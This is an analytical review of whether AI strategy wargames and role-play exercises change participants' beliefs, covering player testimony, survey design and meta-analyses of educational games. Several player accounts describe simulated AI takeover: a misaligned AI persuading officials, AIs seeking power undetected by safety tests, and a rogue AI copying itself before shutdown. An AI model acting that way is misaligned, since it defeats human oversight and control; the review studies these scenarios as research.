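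The facilitators' view combines a value judgment with factual assumptions. Anyone could judge, without playing, that a Chinese victory that preserves Western autonomy is better than extinction. But the view also assumes that China would honour such an agreement, and the games give little reason to expect that. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with large research resources defected. The facilitators say that technical and institutional measures would have to be very robust to stop a winner from breaking its word. However, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it wanted to comply or cheat, and some teams might never have considered cheating if nobody had asked.

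The facilitators learned most from the choices that the rules left to the players. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team about to release radically transformative AI the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and Avin say that no team in the games they observed delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the subject well and had argued for safety earlier in the session. The victory conditions and the approaching end of the afternoon both pushed teams towards release. Even so, a designer who had expected informed players to hold back would have reason to reconsider.

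Events outside the game also affected the facilitators between 2020 and 2024. They say that years of simulating rapid progress had not prepared them for their gut reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022, and that they were already thinking about continued rapid progress because of either the game or their other research. They all now expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, but some are more pessimistic than others. Nobody can say how much of this they would have come to believe from following the news alone.

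### Officials and laboratory staff

The RAND Europe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France are valuable because senior officials rarely take part in anything researchers write up. Shamir and colleagues describe a crisis in two turns. In the first, criminals used a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competing model appeared with the same capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer in the first turn but lost it in the second.

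According to the report, the officials' priorities were for governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, to review how exposed critical infrastructure is, and to build their own capacity to evaluate AI risks. They also wanted international arrangements that can start quickly, and better information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. On communication, they found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

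The officials named these priorities at the end of a session, but it is unclear whether the session changed their minds, because the published summary includes no participant feedback and no record of what they thought beforehand. Some of the priorities also follow closely from the scenario. For example, the officials concluded that governments need independent technical capacity after a scenario in which their government had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They may already have believed this, and the conclusion would count towards the organisers' aim of helping officials engage with emerging risks only if they reached it during the session.

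The report's best evidence is about how participants behaved. Without clear triggers for declaring a crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. An observer can see this without guessing at anyone's beliefs, and officials who have lost half an hour this way have a concrete reason to fix the problem in their own governments. A follow-up could check whether any of the three governments has since adopted such triggers.

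There is much less evidence on laboratory staff. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report separately on the four Intelligence Rising games at AI companies. CSER lists a free-form version of the game for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Laboratories continue to show interest in such games. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session in which people from Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay present *Science 2030*, a game about the next five years of AI in science. According to the announcement, the session will "windtunnel" those years, meaning test how plans hold up in them.

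This gap matters because people who already know a subject may respond quite differently from newcomers. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that after a public talk on AI risk at Harvard, most newcomers raised their estimates of the danger, but no self-described expert did. Impressions of students and policy staff are therefore a poor guide to how a game would affect the people who build AI.

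### What players say moved them

Players' own accounts have an advantage over facilitators' impressions because players know what they believed before the game. The good accounts connect a change of view to a particular moment in play.

Adler makes the strongest claim in his title, that a crisis simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. Before playing, he already agreed with the organisers that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. He says his role showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one that pursues values its makers did not want. He had to work out how to get what his character wanted from the players acting as the US President and his chief of staff. He points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise. That limits what his success or failure could reveal about AI, but he could still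 learn how the human side looks to an adversary.

Another player took part in two variants of the AI Futures exercise. In one, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. The player concluded that China has much less leverage than the US to bring about a pause. In the game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal for fear of opposing Washington, and China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the danger.

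The same player changed their view of how an AI might take over. In the second exercise, persuasion was enough, and it worked even before the AI was superhuman at it. Every important person relied on AI advisers, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The laboratories tested for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so they missed that it was seeking power. The player left thinking that nobody has good tests for power-seeking.

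Someone has to decide during play whether an attempt at persuasion works, and the player was not sure that real AI systems will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. The lesson about safety tests does not depend on how persuasive AI systems are, because a specialist can check the real tests for the same gap.

In a different game, players learned that unplugging a rogue AI may come too late. According to the essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, the players included many well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI misbehaved so openly that they shut it down around the world, but this took a few months, and by then copies were hiding on a few computers, and the players lost. The delay is a useful detail because people who talk about switching an AI off rarely ask how long it would take. The loss was decided in a discussion at the end, when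 the players largely agreed that the surviving AI would outmanoeuvre everyone else by some method they might never think of, so a more sceptical group might have won the same game.

Three of the five players in an early online session of Intelligence Rising wrote about it, as did Gruetzemacher, who ran it. The American team spent several rounds building an agreement to stop research on more capable AI and to make safety research public. China signed it but kept building up its cyber power. When China came close to winning that way, the Americans told Alphabet that they would overlook some forbidden work on cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the US responded with nuclear weapons, and China eventually won.

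One of the two American players wrote that he found it unnerving how easily he gave up cooperation for a slim chance of winning. The agreement had fallen apart in about ten minutes. For two of those minutes, he could see what was happening but did nothing, because his team had already used both of its actions for that turn. He said he had never before had a gut sense of how small mistakes might lead to disaster. Part of that lesson came from the game's limit of two actions per turn, which a real president does not face. He also admitted he had realised that another team's victory was better for everyone than a catastrophe, but had set this aside to keep the game competitive.

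The player who ran China drew a lesson from the game but did not change his mind. He asked for the role because he expected the others to be kind people who wanted a happy ending, and he hoped to show them the danger of cooperating with someone ruthless. Afterwards he concluded that opportunists who hide their intentions can beat people who are open about meaning well. He had played before, which he thought gave him a slightly unfair advantage. At one point he left a Chinese concession out of a revised draft, which the Americans then signed in a hurry. His account is good evidence that one determined player can use a game to demonstrate what he already believes. The other players did not know his plan and may have thought they had learned something about China.

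Alphabet's player mostly learned about the game itself. He thought his biggest mistake was doing the forbidden research openly, and said he had not really understood how secret actions worked. The speed and aggression of China's response shocked him, because earlier research by companies outside the game's teams had brought no such response.

The session also shows why facilitators' memories need checking. In Gruetzemacher's summary at the time, China spent years on safety validation before it fully deployed its winning system. The later study reports that no team ever delayed release over imminent safety concerns. Both can be true if the facilitators did not count a winner with no serious rival left, or if they meant something narrower by "imminent", but someone who read only the study would not suspect that such a case existed.

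*Age of Intelligence*, from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), describes a three-hour game in which thirty students and staff played five teams of countries and companies, along with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. One interviewee said, much like the American player, that it is easy to let your morals slide when there are material goals to achieve. The organisers add that playing a role helped participants understand opposing views. They promised a later report on how players' understanding of AI ethics had changed.

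The two remarks come from different games in different countries, and both are more about the player than about AI. People who meant to behave well found that they did not once they had points to win. This may be the most distinctive thing a game can teach, since people listening to a lecture on racing have no chance to cut corners themselves.

One player who had tried both *The Endgame* and the AI Futures exercise thought they had perhaps learned about as much from an hour and a half of *The Endgame* as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise. The player did not say what they had learned, and people have less left to learn from whichever game they play second. If the player's judgment is right, though, organisers could reach four times as many officials in the same number of hours by using the shorter game.

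### Players who doubted the rulings

Several of these players distrusted what happened in their games. The player who compared the short and long games found the game masters' improvised calls frustrating in both. The player representing China in the online session thought the game gave a few individuals too much influence and too clear a view of what their actions would do. He also noticed that nobody mentioned the worldwide recession that an American collapse would surely have caused.

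A more serious problem in his account is that the facilitator's adjudication influenced the turning point of the session, the attack on Alphabet's headquarters. He had considered only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until the facilitator told him, in a private call, that other countries would condone the use of military force. The other players could not have known this, and Alphabet's player drew conclusions about how aggressively China would respond to a breach when part of the aggression had come from the facilitator. Gruetzemacher thought he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, and said that the move had caught him off guard.

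After the second AI Futures exercise, an organiser thought that China could have played more boldly, although it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. A reader objected that the future will probably contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, and that using a handful of AI players greatly simplifies this. A participant replied that the game had allowed for many AIs, but that the five largest groups controlled about 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people.

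Players can doubt a ruling and still learn from the session, and some doubt helps. The player who questioned whether real AI will be so persuasive is less likely to repeat the game's ending as a forecast. Players who accept every ruling are more likely to mistake a facilitator's opinion for something they learned from experience. Organisers could identify these players by asking everyone, before the debrief, which events they found least believable and who they think caused them.

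### From testimony to measurement

Testimony is most useful for deciding what to measure. A general question such as "Did the game change your views?" invites a polite yes. The accounts above suggest sharper questions, which an organiser could put to players before the game and again afterwards:

| Change that someone reports | Question that would test it |
|---|---|
| Players become humbler about forecasts | Between which two years are you 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive? |
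| Concern moves from privacy and bias to catastrophe | Rank these six AI risks by how much of your government's attention each deserves |
| An AI race looks more likely to cause war | How likely is it that a state will use force against a rival's AI project by 2040? |
| Players understand other actors better | How did Chinese officials answer this survey question? (An organiser needs their real answers to score the guesses) |
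| Shutting down a rogue AI looks harder | How likely is it that governments could contain an AI that had copied itself to other computers? |
| Good intentions give way under competition | In this situation, would you delay the release of your AI system? (The organiser compares the answer with what the player does in the game) |

Players may adjust their opinions to please the organisers, but the last question asks what they did in front of everyone two hours earlier, which is harder to misreport.

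Published accounts don't show how common any of these changes is, because people with a story to tell are more likely to write one. Suppose one player in ten has a real change of mind and is twenty times as likely as the other players to post about the game. About 70 percent of the posts would then describe a change of mind. Based on the usual group sizes, Intelligence Rising's 43 games had between 400 and 750 places for players, and the three accounts from the online session cover three of them.

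Organisers also choose whom to invite. The *AGI × Animals Wargame*, a three-hour adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise, selected participants for their potential influence on the animal movement. This makes sense if the aim is to shape the movement's strategy, but even a complete set of participants' accounts would describe an unusual group.

The size of the change is just as uncertain. Players who report "a gut sense" or "a better understanding" may mean a small shift in emphasis or a new view of the world. None of the players described here gave probabilities from both before and after the game. With both, readers could at least see whether a player had gone from 5 percent to 6 percent or to 50.

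These reports offer little evidence about how long the effects last. Facilitators see most players for a single afternoon, and the players in the online session wrote their accounts within days of the game's nuclear exchange. Only the facilitators' own beliefs have been followed for years, and they kept playing.

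## Surveys before and after

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after survey of an AI strategy game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced evaluations of Intelligence Rising, but these do not seem to have come out yet. The nearest evidence comes from a large study of a climate negotiation game and three small studies of games about misinformation or algorithmic bias. Two other projects measured beliefs about AI risk before and after a talk or a long argument, without a game.

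### How such a survey works

The organiser decides what the game should change and writes questions to measure that change. Each player gets a code, so that the organiser can match the two sets of answers without knowing who gave them. Players answer before the briefing, because role sheets and introductory slides may already affect their views. After the game they answer identically worded questions. The organiser subtracts each player's first answer from the second and averages the differences. If the second survey comes after the debrief, the measured change includes any effect of the debrief as well as the play. To separate the two, the organiser needs an additional survey between the play and the debrief.

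Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the average change into an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average after − average before) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two surveys, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

An average can hide a lot of movement. Suppose six players estimate the chance, in percent, that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The numbers in this table are invented:

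| Player | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| B | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| D | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| E | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| F | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **0** |

Every player's answer changed between the two surveys, by 13 points on average, and the gap between the most and the least worried player shrank from 70 points to 40. The smaller gap would be a good result if the organiser wanted a divided group to come closer together. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss these changes and conclude that the game had done nothing, so organisers should publish how many players moved in each direction and how far.

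### What else can change the answers

Demand effects can arise whenever players sense which answers the organisers hope for. Anonymous answers reduce them, and so does a gap between the surveys, since players then find it harder to remember their first answers and adjust the later ones accordingly. In *Breaking the News*, a study of a misinformation game, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sent players the first questionnaire 7 to 10 days before play for this reason. But a longer gap also leaves more time for outside events to change players' views. If a company releases a striking new AI model between the first survey and the game, the organiser can't tell whether the release or the game made players more worried.

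Some players leave without answering the second survey. Matching answers by person lets the organiser compare the same people before and after, but those who answer both surveys may be the ones who liked the game most. A careful organiser reports how many players answered both and whether those who left had different views at the start.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Every survey answer contains some chance. A person who thinks the risk is somewhere between 50 and 80 percent may write 75 one day and 60 the next. The people with the highest first answers include many whose chance error was upward that day, so their second answers tend to be lower even if nothing has happened in between. For the same reason, the lowest answers tend to rise. If *m* is the group's average and *r* is the correlation between the two surveys, someone who first answered *x* will on average answer

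*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

the second time, provided that nothing real has changed. With an average of 35 and a correlation of 0.7, a player who first said 75 would on average say 63, and one who said 5 would say 14. So part of the movement in the invented table could be noise. The organiser could check by surveying players twice before the game and seeing how much their answers drift on their own.

Regression to the mean shifts the average of a whole group only if the organiser chose the group for its extreme answers. An organiser who invites officials because they dismissed AI risk in an earlier survey will probably see their estimates of the risk rise, whatever the game is like.

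Players also answer the second survey with the story fresh in their minds. Someone who has just watched an AI seize power can picture it easily, and people tend to judge events they can picture as more likely. The effect may fade within weeks, but only a later survey could show whether it does.

### The games that researchers have surveyed

In *World Climate*, players negotiate as the United States, the European Union, China, India and two blocs that cover all other countries. They try to agree on emission cuts that would keep warming well below 2 degrees. The facilitator enters their pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates the resulting temperature in about a second. The organisers say the first round of pledges always falls short. Players ask why, the facilitator explains, and they negotiate again. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate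 action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys from 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. Most sessions were held in schools and universities, and they lasted from 90 minutes to three hours.

The other games are further from a policy role-play:

- Li (2025), in *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, tested a single-player story game on 42 university students. The player is a journalist investigating why a company's hiring system keeps rejecting a well-qualified woman.
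- Tang and colleagues studied 47 people who played in pairs during a fictional epidemic. One played an influencer promoting an untested remedy, the other a journalist debunking the claims, and a language model played five citizens whose trust they competed for.
- Henderson (2025), in *The Misinformation Game*, studied 118 adults in the east of England who played a card game called *Fake News*. Groups of two to four built a misleading article about immigration by choosing the cards that suited their character.

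Political scientists have long used role-play in teaching, but their literature on it concentrates on students, according to Alejandro, Maertens and colleagues (2024) in *Role-Play Simulations for Decision Making in Contexts of Uncertainty*. They ran two half-day simulations in Lausanne, with questionnaires before and after, in which 12 policy makers played scientists and 12 scientists played politicians. Their article is about how to recruit and manage such players, so the numbers below come from the other four studies.

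### Knowledge

The most convincing gain in *World Climate* was in players' understanding of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, which even educated people often get wrong. The concentration rises for as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, so keeping emissions steady doesn't keep the concentration steady. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that 33 percent of players understood this before the session and 50 percent afterwards. The gain is convincing because players who wanted to please the organisers would still have had to know the right answer. However, the facilitator taught the point directly, often by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub, and nobody knows whether players would have learned as much from the explanation alone.

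Li's students rated their own knowledge of algorithmic bias at 3.72 out of 5 before the game and 4.01 afterwards, a medium effect. The ratings came from agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I know what 'systemic bias' means", which measures confidence more than knowledge. Li also asked one question with a right answer, but only after the game. About 84 percent of students got it right, though many of them may have already known the answer before playing.

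Participants' confidence and knowledge can change independently. Tang and colleagues gave players 20 headlines to sort into real and fake. The average score rose from 11.5 to 12.5, where guessing would give 10, but players became no more confident that they could spot fake news. In a comparison group of 50 people who spent about an hour reading examples of misinformation, confidence rose but scores did not improve significantly, so self-ratings alone would have made reading look more effective than the game.

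Henderson found no significant improvement among British adults. Players rated the persuasiveness of a fake article at 3.43 out of 7 before the game and 3.35 after it, while their ratings of its reliability rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.04. An earlier study of the same game with Dutch teenagers found that it worked. Henderson suggests several reasons for the difference, including that only 14 percent of the British adults were mostly or completely unfamiliar with the immigration debate, and that many had already given the fake articles the lowest possible rating, so their ratings could not improve.

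Yet Henderson also observed sessions and interviewed players, and concluded from this that the game was a good setting for them to learn together. Both findings may be right, since players can learn things that a rating scale does not measure. But researchers with only the interviews would have judged the game a success, and so far there is little evidence of any other kind about AI strategy games.

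### Concern

The largest effect in *World Climate* was on urgency, a score from 0 to 1 that combines six questions about feelings such as worry, anger and fear. The score rose from 0.74 to 0.79, with an effect size of 0.38. Hope also rose, from 0.61 to 0.65. Among American players who opposed government regulation of markets, a view that often goes with doubts about climate change, urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

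The study by Rooney-Varga and colleagues deals well with self-selection. For 44 percent of participants, the session was a compulsory part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. Drop-out is a bigger problem, because only 42 percent of participants gave usable answers to both surveys, and in one session only 12 percent did. Sessions with high and low response rates had similar results, which is reassuring, but people who answered both surveys had started with more education and a stronger intention to act than those who answered only the first. If the missing 58 percent did not change, the average gain in urgency across everyone who played would be about 0.02.

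Rooney-Varga and colleagues also compared the third of players with the lowest starting scores to the third with the highest. Urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 in the low group and fell from 0.88 to 0.87 in the high group. They attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, meaning that people who are already very concerned have little room to become more so. They conclude that the simulation works for people who begin with little engagement.

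Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.68 between players' first and second urgency scores. If the game had raised everyone's urgency by 0.05 and all other movement were noise, the formula above would give an average of 0.69 for the low group and about 0.88 for the high group, almost exactly what the survey found. Some of the movement may still reflect real differences in how people responded, but the comparison is weak evidence that the game works best on unconcerned players. The average gain across all players doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't select players by their scores.

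Demand effects are the main worry in Li's study. The share of students who disagreed that algorithms deserve more trust than humans rose from 36 to 67 percent, a large change for a short game. But to finish the story, players had to collect evidence against the hiring system and present it to the company's chief executive. Right afterward, they were asked whether such systems are fair, so nearly all of them could probably tell which answer the designer preferred.

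### Intentions and policy views

*World Climate* players' intention to act rose from 0.81 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018), led with a different result, that 81 percent of participants had become more motivated to combat climate change. This figure comes from a single question asked only after the session, to which 40 percent answered that their motivation had increased a lot and 41 percent a little. Both results can be true because many people can each change slightly, but a reader who saw only the 81 percent figure would expect a much larger rise than 0.04.

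Rooney-Varga and colleagues then asked which changes went together. Players whose urgency or hope increased also tended to report a stronger intention to act. Players who gained knowledge did not show this tendency once the analysis accounted for their feelings. All the changes came from the same pair of surveys, so this can't show that feelings caused the intentions. Enthusiastic players may have marked everything higher the second time. Still, players may leave a teaching game determined to do something about a risk without understanding it any better.

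Tang and colleagues asked their players how likely they were to use various ways of checking online information. The average answer rose from about 60 to 69 out of 100, but intentions also rose among people who had only read examples. In interviews, only four of the 47 players said the game had made them more likely to take action against misinformation, and most said they might not challenge it publicly. Li asked about intentions only after play, so the students' average of 4 out of 5 for reporting an unfair AI decision may have been the same before the game.

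None of the game studies measured a change in support for a particular policy. The intention score for *World Climate* players included how likely they said they were to take political action in support of climate policy, but the reported results don't show whether they came to prefer a carbon tax, a ban or a subsidy. This is a serious gap for AI strategy games, whose organisers often hope to influence officials' decisions on specific policies such as export controls or safety testing.

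### Nine weeks later

Henderson's is the only one of these game studies with a long follow-up. Nine weeks after play, the average persuasiveness rating was 3.61, slightly but not significantly worse than before the game. About a fifth of the players had dropped out by then. Players answered the first two surveys in front of the researcher and the last one at home, so Henderson also compared the final answers with those of 60 people who had filled in the same survey online without playing, and again found no significant difference.

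The card game produced no measurable initial improvement, so the follow-up can't show how quickly an improvement fades. Henderson cites earlier research on misinformation games in which players improved at first and then lost some of the gain. Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed *World Climate* players within minutes or days of the session, so their results don't show how long the rise in urgency lasted.

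### Changing minds about AI risk without a game

An hour of talk and discussion can also shift people's survey answers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies can proceed largely unimpeded.

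Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares also report that the median, the middle answer, rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, and this larger rise was a move from one range to the next. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

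The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The 15 who had heard a little raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and the other eight did not change theirs. All these groups started with similar estimates, so regression to the mean probably does not explain the difference between them. Demand effects are more plausible, since newcomers may be more willing to agree with a confident speaker, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates.

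The event also came closer than any of the games to measuring a policy view. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. But the statement is very general, and people with opposite views on regulation could support it.

People with firm views are much harder to persuade. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and looked for the questions on which their disagreement depended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from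 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

Even the drop from 25 to 20 percent was partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Without the follow-up question about their reasons, a reader might have attributed the drop to the sceptics' arguments.

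Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from a simple misunderstanding. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found, about what AI systems would be able to do by 2030, would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Players in an AI strategy game could likewise come to understand an opposing view thoroughly without changing their own estimates. That would be a success for a game meant to teach, but a survey that measured only estimates of the probability of catastrophe would not show it.

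### What to expect from AI strategy games

*World Climate* is the best guide available, and it suggests that an AI strategy game could make players somewhat more concerned on the day they play. The other results suggest that the change would be smaller among people who know the subject, which matters for Intelligence Rising because most of its players came from circles already interested in AI risk. Players' own accounts of a game's effect will probably sound more dramatic than the changes in their matched answers, as the 81 percent figure did.

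The comparison is weakest in explaining what a rise in concern means. *World Climate* uses the C-ROADS model, which closely reproduces the historical climate record and takes its assumptions from peer-reviewed science. Players who become more alarmed after seeing its projections have therefore moved towards what climate scientists believe. AI strategy games have no such agreed view behind them, so the same rise in a survey score could mean that players learned something or that they absorbed the facilitator's opinion.

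Most people in the *World Climate* sessions were students, and none of these studies has published results for serving ministers or senior civil servants. Some officials may react like the newcomers at Harvard, but those who have thought about AI for years may be closer to the forecasters who spent 80 hours on it and hardly changed their minds.

An organiser could easily replace much of this guesswork by surveying players before and after the game. By the usual statistical standards, about 35 players, or four typical sessions of Intelligence Rising, would be enough to detect a shift as consistent as the one in *World Climate* players' sense of urgency. A safe sample would be larger, because players in the same session influence one another.

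Officials are harder to survey in useful numbers. Alejandro and colleagues needed 12 months, an organising team of seven and a project manager to bring 24 people together for half a day. They also advise organisers to ask around about whether a prospective participant is disrespectful or difficult to work with, which improves the event but makes the sample unusually cooperative. RAND Europe had 15 to 20 officials in each of its exercises, too few for a reliable result from one session. Organisers could combine answers across sessions and countries if they asked every group of officials the same few questions, including one about a specific policy.

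## Controlled experiments on games, role-play and imagined futures

A before-and-after survey can't show how much players' views would have changed without the game. Measuring that requires a control group, ideally one chosen at random, so that only chance determines who plays. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on an AI strategy game, but researchers have run many on other educational games. Since the 1950s, psychologists have also tested the effects of arguing for an assigned position and of imagining a future in detail, both of which players do in AI strategy games.

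### Games against ordinary teaching

Most experiments on educational games compare a game with a lecture, a text or a set of exercises on the same material. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies into one weighted average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 77 comparisons involving 5,547 learners. It found an effect on learning of 0.29, measured as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the players' average score and the control group's, divided by the spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average player scored higher than about 61 percent of the control group.

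That average covers very different results. The table gives some of them, with the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well (the 95 percent confidence interval):

| Comparisons | Effect on learning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Game combined with other teaching | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Game alone | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Several sessions | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
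| One session | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Learners not assigned at random | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Learners assigned at random | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Adults (only two comparisons) | 0.50 | −0.10 to 1.10 |

An organiser of AI games should worry most that the effects are close to zero both for single sessions and in studies with random assignment. Almost all AI strategy games last a single session, and random assignment is the best protection against comparing a keen class with a bored one. The two results may come partly from the same studies, since a researcher can randomise an afternoon in a laboratory more easily than a school term, so they are not necessarily independent evidence.

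Delayed tests gave more encouraging results, with an advantage for players of 0.36 across 16 comparisons. In the nine comparisons that used a single session and tested learners twice, the advantage was 0.14 straight after the session and 0.40 later. Wouters and colleagues suggest that players may process the material more deeply, which helps once learners have forgotten the wording of a lecture. Nine comparisons are not many, but an organiser who tests players only straight after the session may miss the benefit.

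Motivation is often the main argument for using a game. The effect on motivation was 0.26, but the range, −0.03 to 0.56, includes zero. One explanation Wouters and colleagues offer is that people choose the games they play for fun, while a teacher chooses the educational game and decides when it ends. Officials sent to a simulation by their ministry, like the pupils, don't choose the game or when it ends.

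The advantage of combining a game with other teaching supports what AI game organisers say about the debrief. Players can learn to act well in a game without being able to explain what they know, and discussion makes them put it into words. But the evidence for this advantage comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. A meta-analysis of digital games for school and university students (Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth, 2016) found a similar overall advantage of 0.33 and no clear extra benefit from added teaching. To test whether the debrief helps in an AI game, an organiser would have to randomly assign groups to have it before or after the final survey.

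*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 comparisons covering 6,476 trainees, all working adults. Trainees who used simulation games scored 11 percent higher than control groups on factual knowledge, 14 percent higher on practical skills and 9 percent higher on later tests. Their confidence that they could do the task was 20 percent higher. These percentages come from different scales, but they fit the warning from the misinformation studies that confidence and knowledge should be measured separately.

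Wouters and colleagues report that Sitzmann also found that the control group did better than the players when a game was the only form of teaching. They add that the studies showed strong publication bias. Researchers were more likely to publish results that favoured games, so the true advantages are probably smaller than the published ones.

The control group's activity matters just as much. Barbero, Bonsangue and Hermans (2024) reviewed controlled experiments on games in higher education and found that researchers often describe the control group's teaching poorly. A comparison with an hour of free time can show that an AI game teaches something, but an organiser about to ask an official for four hours needs to know whether playing adds anything over a good seminar on the same material.

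The most relevant recent evidence on attitudes comes from health education. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants. The games had an effect of 0.66 on knowledge and 0.50 on attitudes (including beliefs and intentions). After a single session, the effects were 0.43 on knowledge and 0.30 on attitudes. These effects are much larger than the 0.08 that Wouters and colleagues found in randomised studies, perhaps partly because some control groups received no teaching.

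The results of the health trials also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one game. Huang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new game's effect would probably fall. For attitudes, it ran from −0.42 to 1.43, so a new game could work extremely well or shift attitudes in the wrong direction. Like *World Climate*, health games also usually have a scientific consensus behind them, which AI strategy games lack.

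Very little of this research concerns professionals, and the meta-analyses don't report effects on support for contested policies. Huang and colleagues excluded professional training. *Game-Based Learning and Gamification in Laparoscopic Skills Education* covers surgeons' skills, which are far easier to score than a minister's judgment. Even so, its comparison of games with no training includes only three studies, with 95 participants. The estimated effect was −0.04, with a range from −7.14 to 7.06, which is too wide to show whether the games helped.

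Classroom wargames are closer in form to AI strategy games, but the evidence on them is no better. *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education* (Bennerstedt and Sjöblom, 2026) found only fifteen peer-reviewed empirical studies from 2014 to 2024. Many reported gains in engagement, decision-making or understanding, but they often assessed learning in limited and inconsistent ways, and there was little research on long-term effects or on the debrief.

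Measuring what students learned requires a test, because their own impressions can be wrong. *Wargaming Preferences* (2024), an article on how military students regard classroom games, describes an experiment in a Harvard physics class where students felt they had learned less from active exercises than from lectures but had actually learned more. Players of AI games could also underestimate how much they learned, or overestimate it if the game was exciting.

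### Arguing for an assigned position

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King published an experiment on what happens to people who argue aloud for a view they do not hold. Students met in small groups and took turns to give a short talk from a prepared outline while the others listened. The talks forecast how many cinemas would survive competition from television, how much meat would be available, and how soon researchers would find a cure for the common cold. Each outline argued for a much lower figure than the students had typically given beforehand. Speakers moved further towards the outline's figure than listeners did on cinemas and meat, but not on the cold cure.

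The speakers and listeners had heard the same arguments, so information can't explain the difference. Janis and King suspected that improvising mattered, because speakers who have to fill out an outline come up with arguments and examples that they find convincing. In a second experiment, published in 1956, they found that students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud, although the readers were more satisfied with their performance. An AI strategy game involves hours of improvising. A player who has to defend an export ban as President of the United States will look for the best arguments for it and may leave liking the policy more.

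A recent replication supports part of this. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. Those who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended. The researchers also expected a bigger change among people who felt free to refuse, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts, but found no significant difference. The effect of arguing therefore seems real, but its explanation is still disputed. Writing an essay alone is much less absorbing than playing a head of state, and nobody knows whether the effect is larger in a game.

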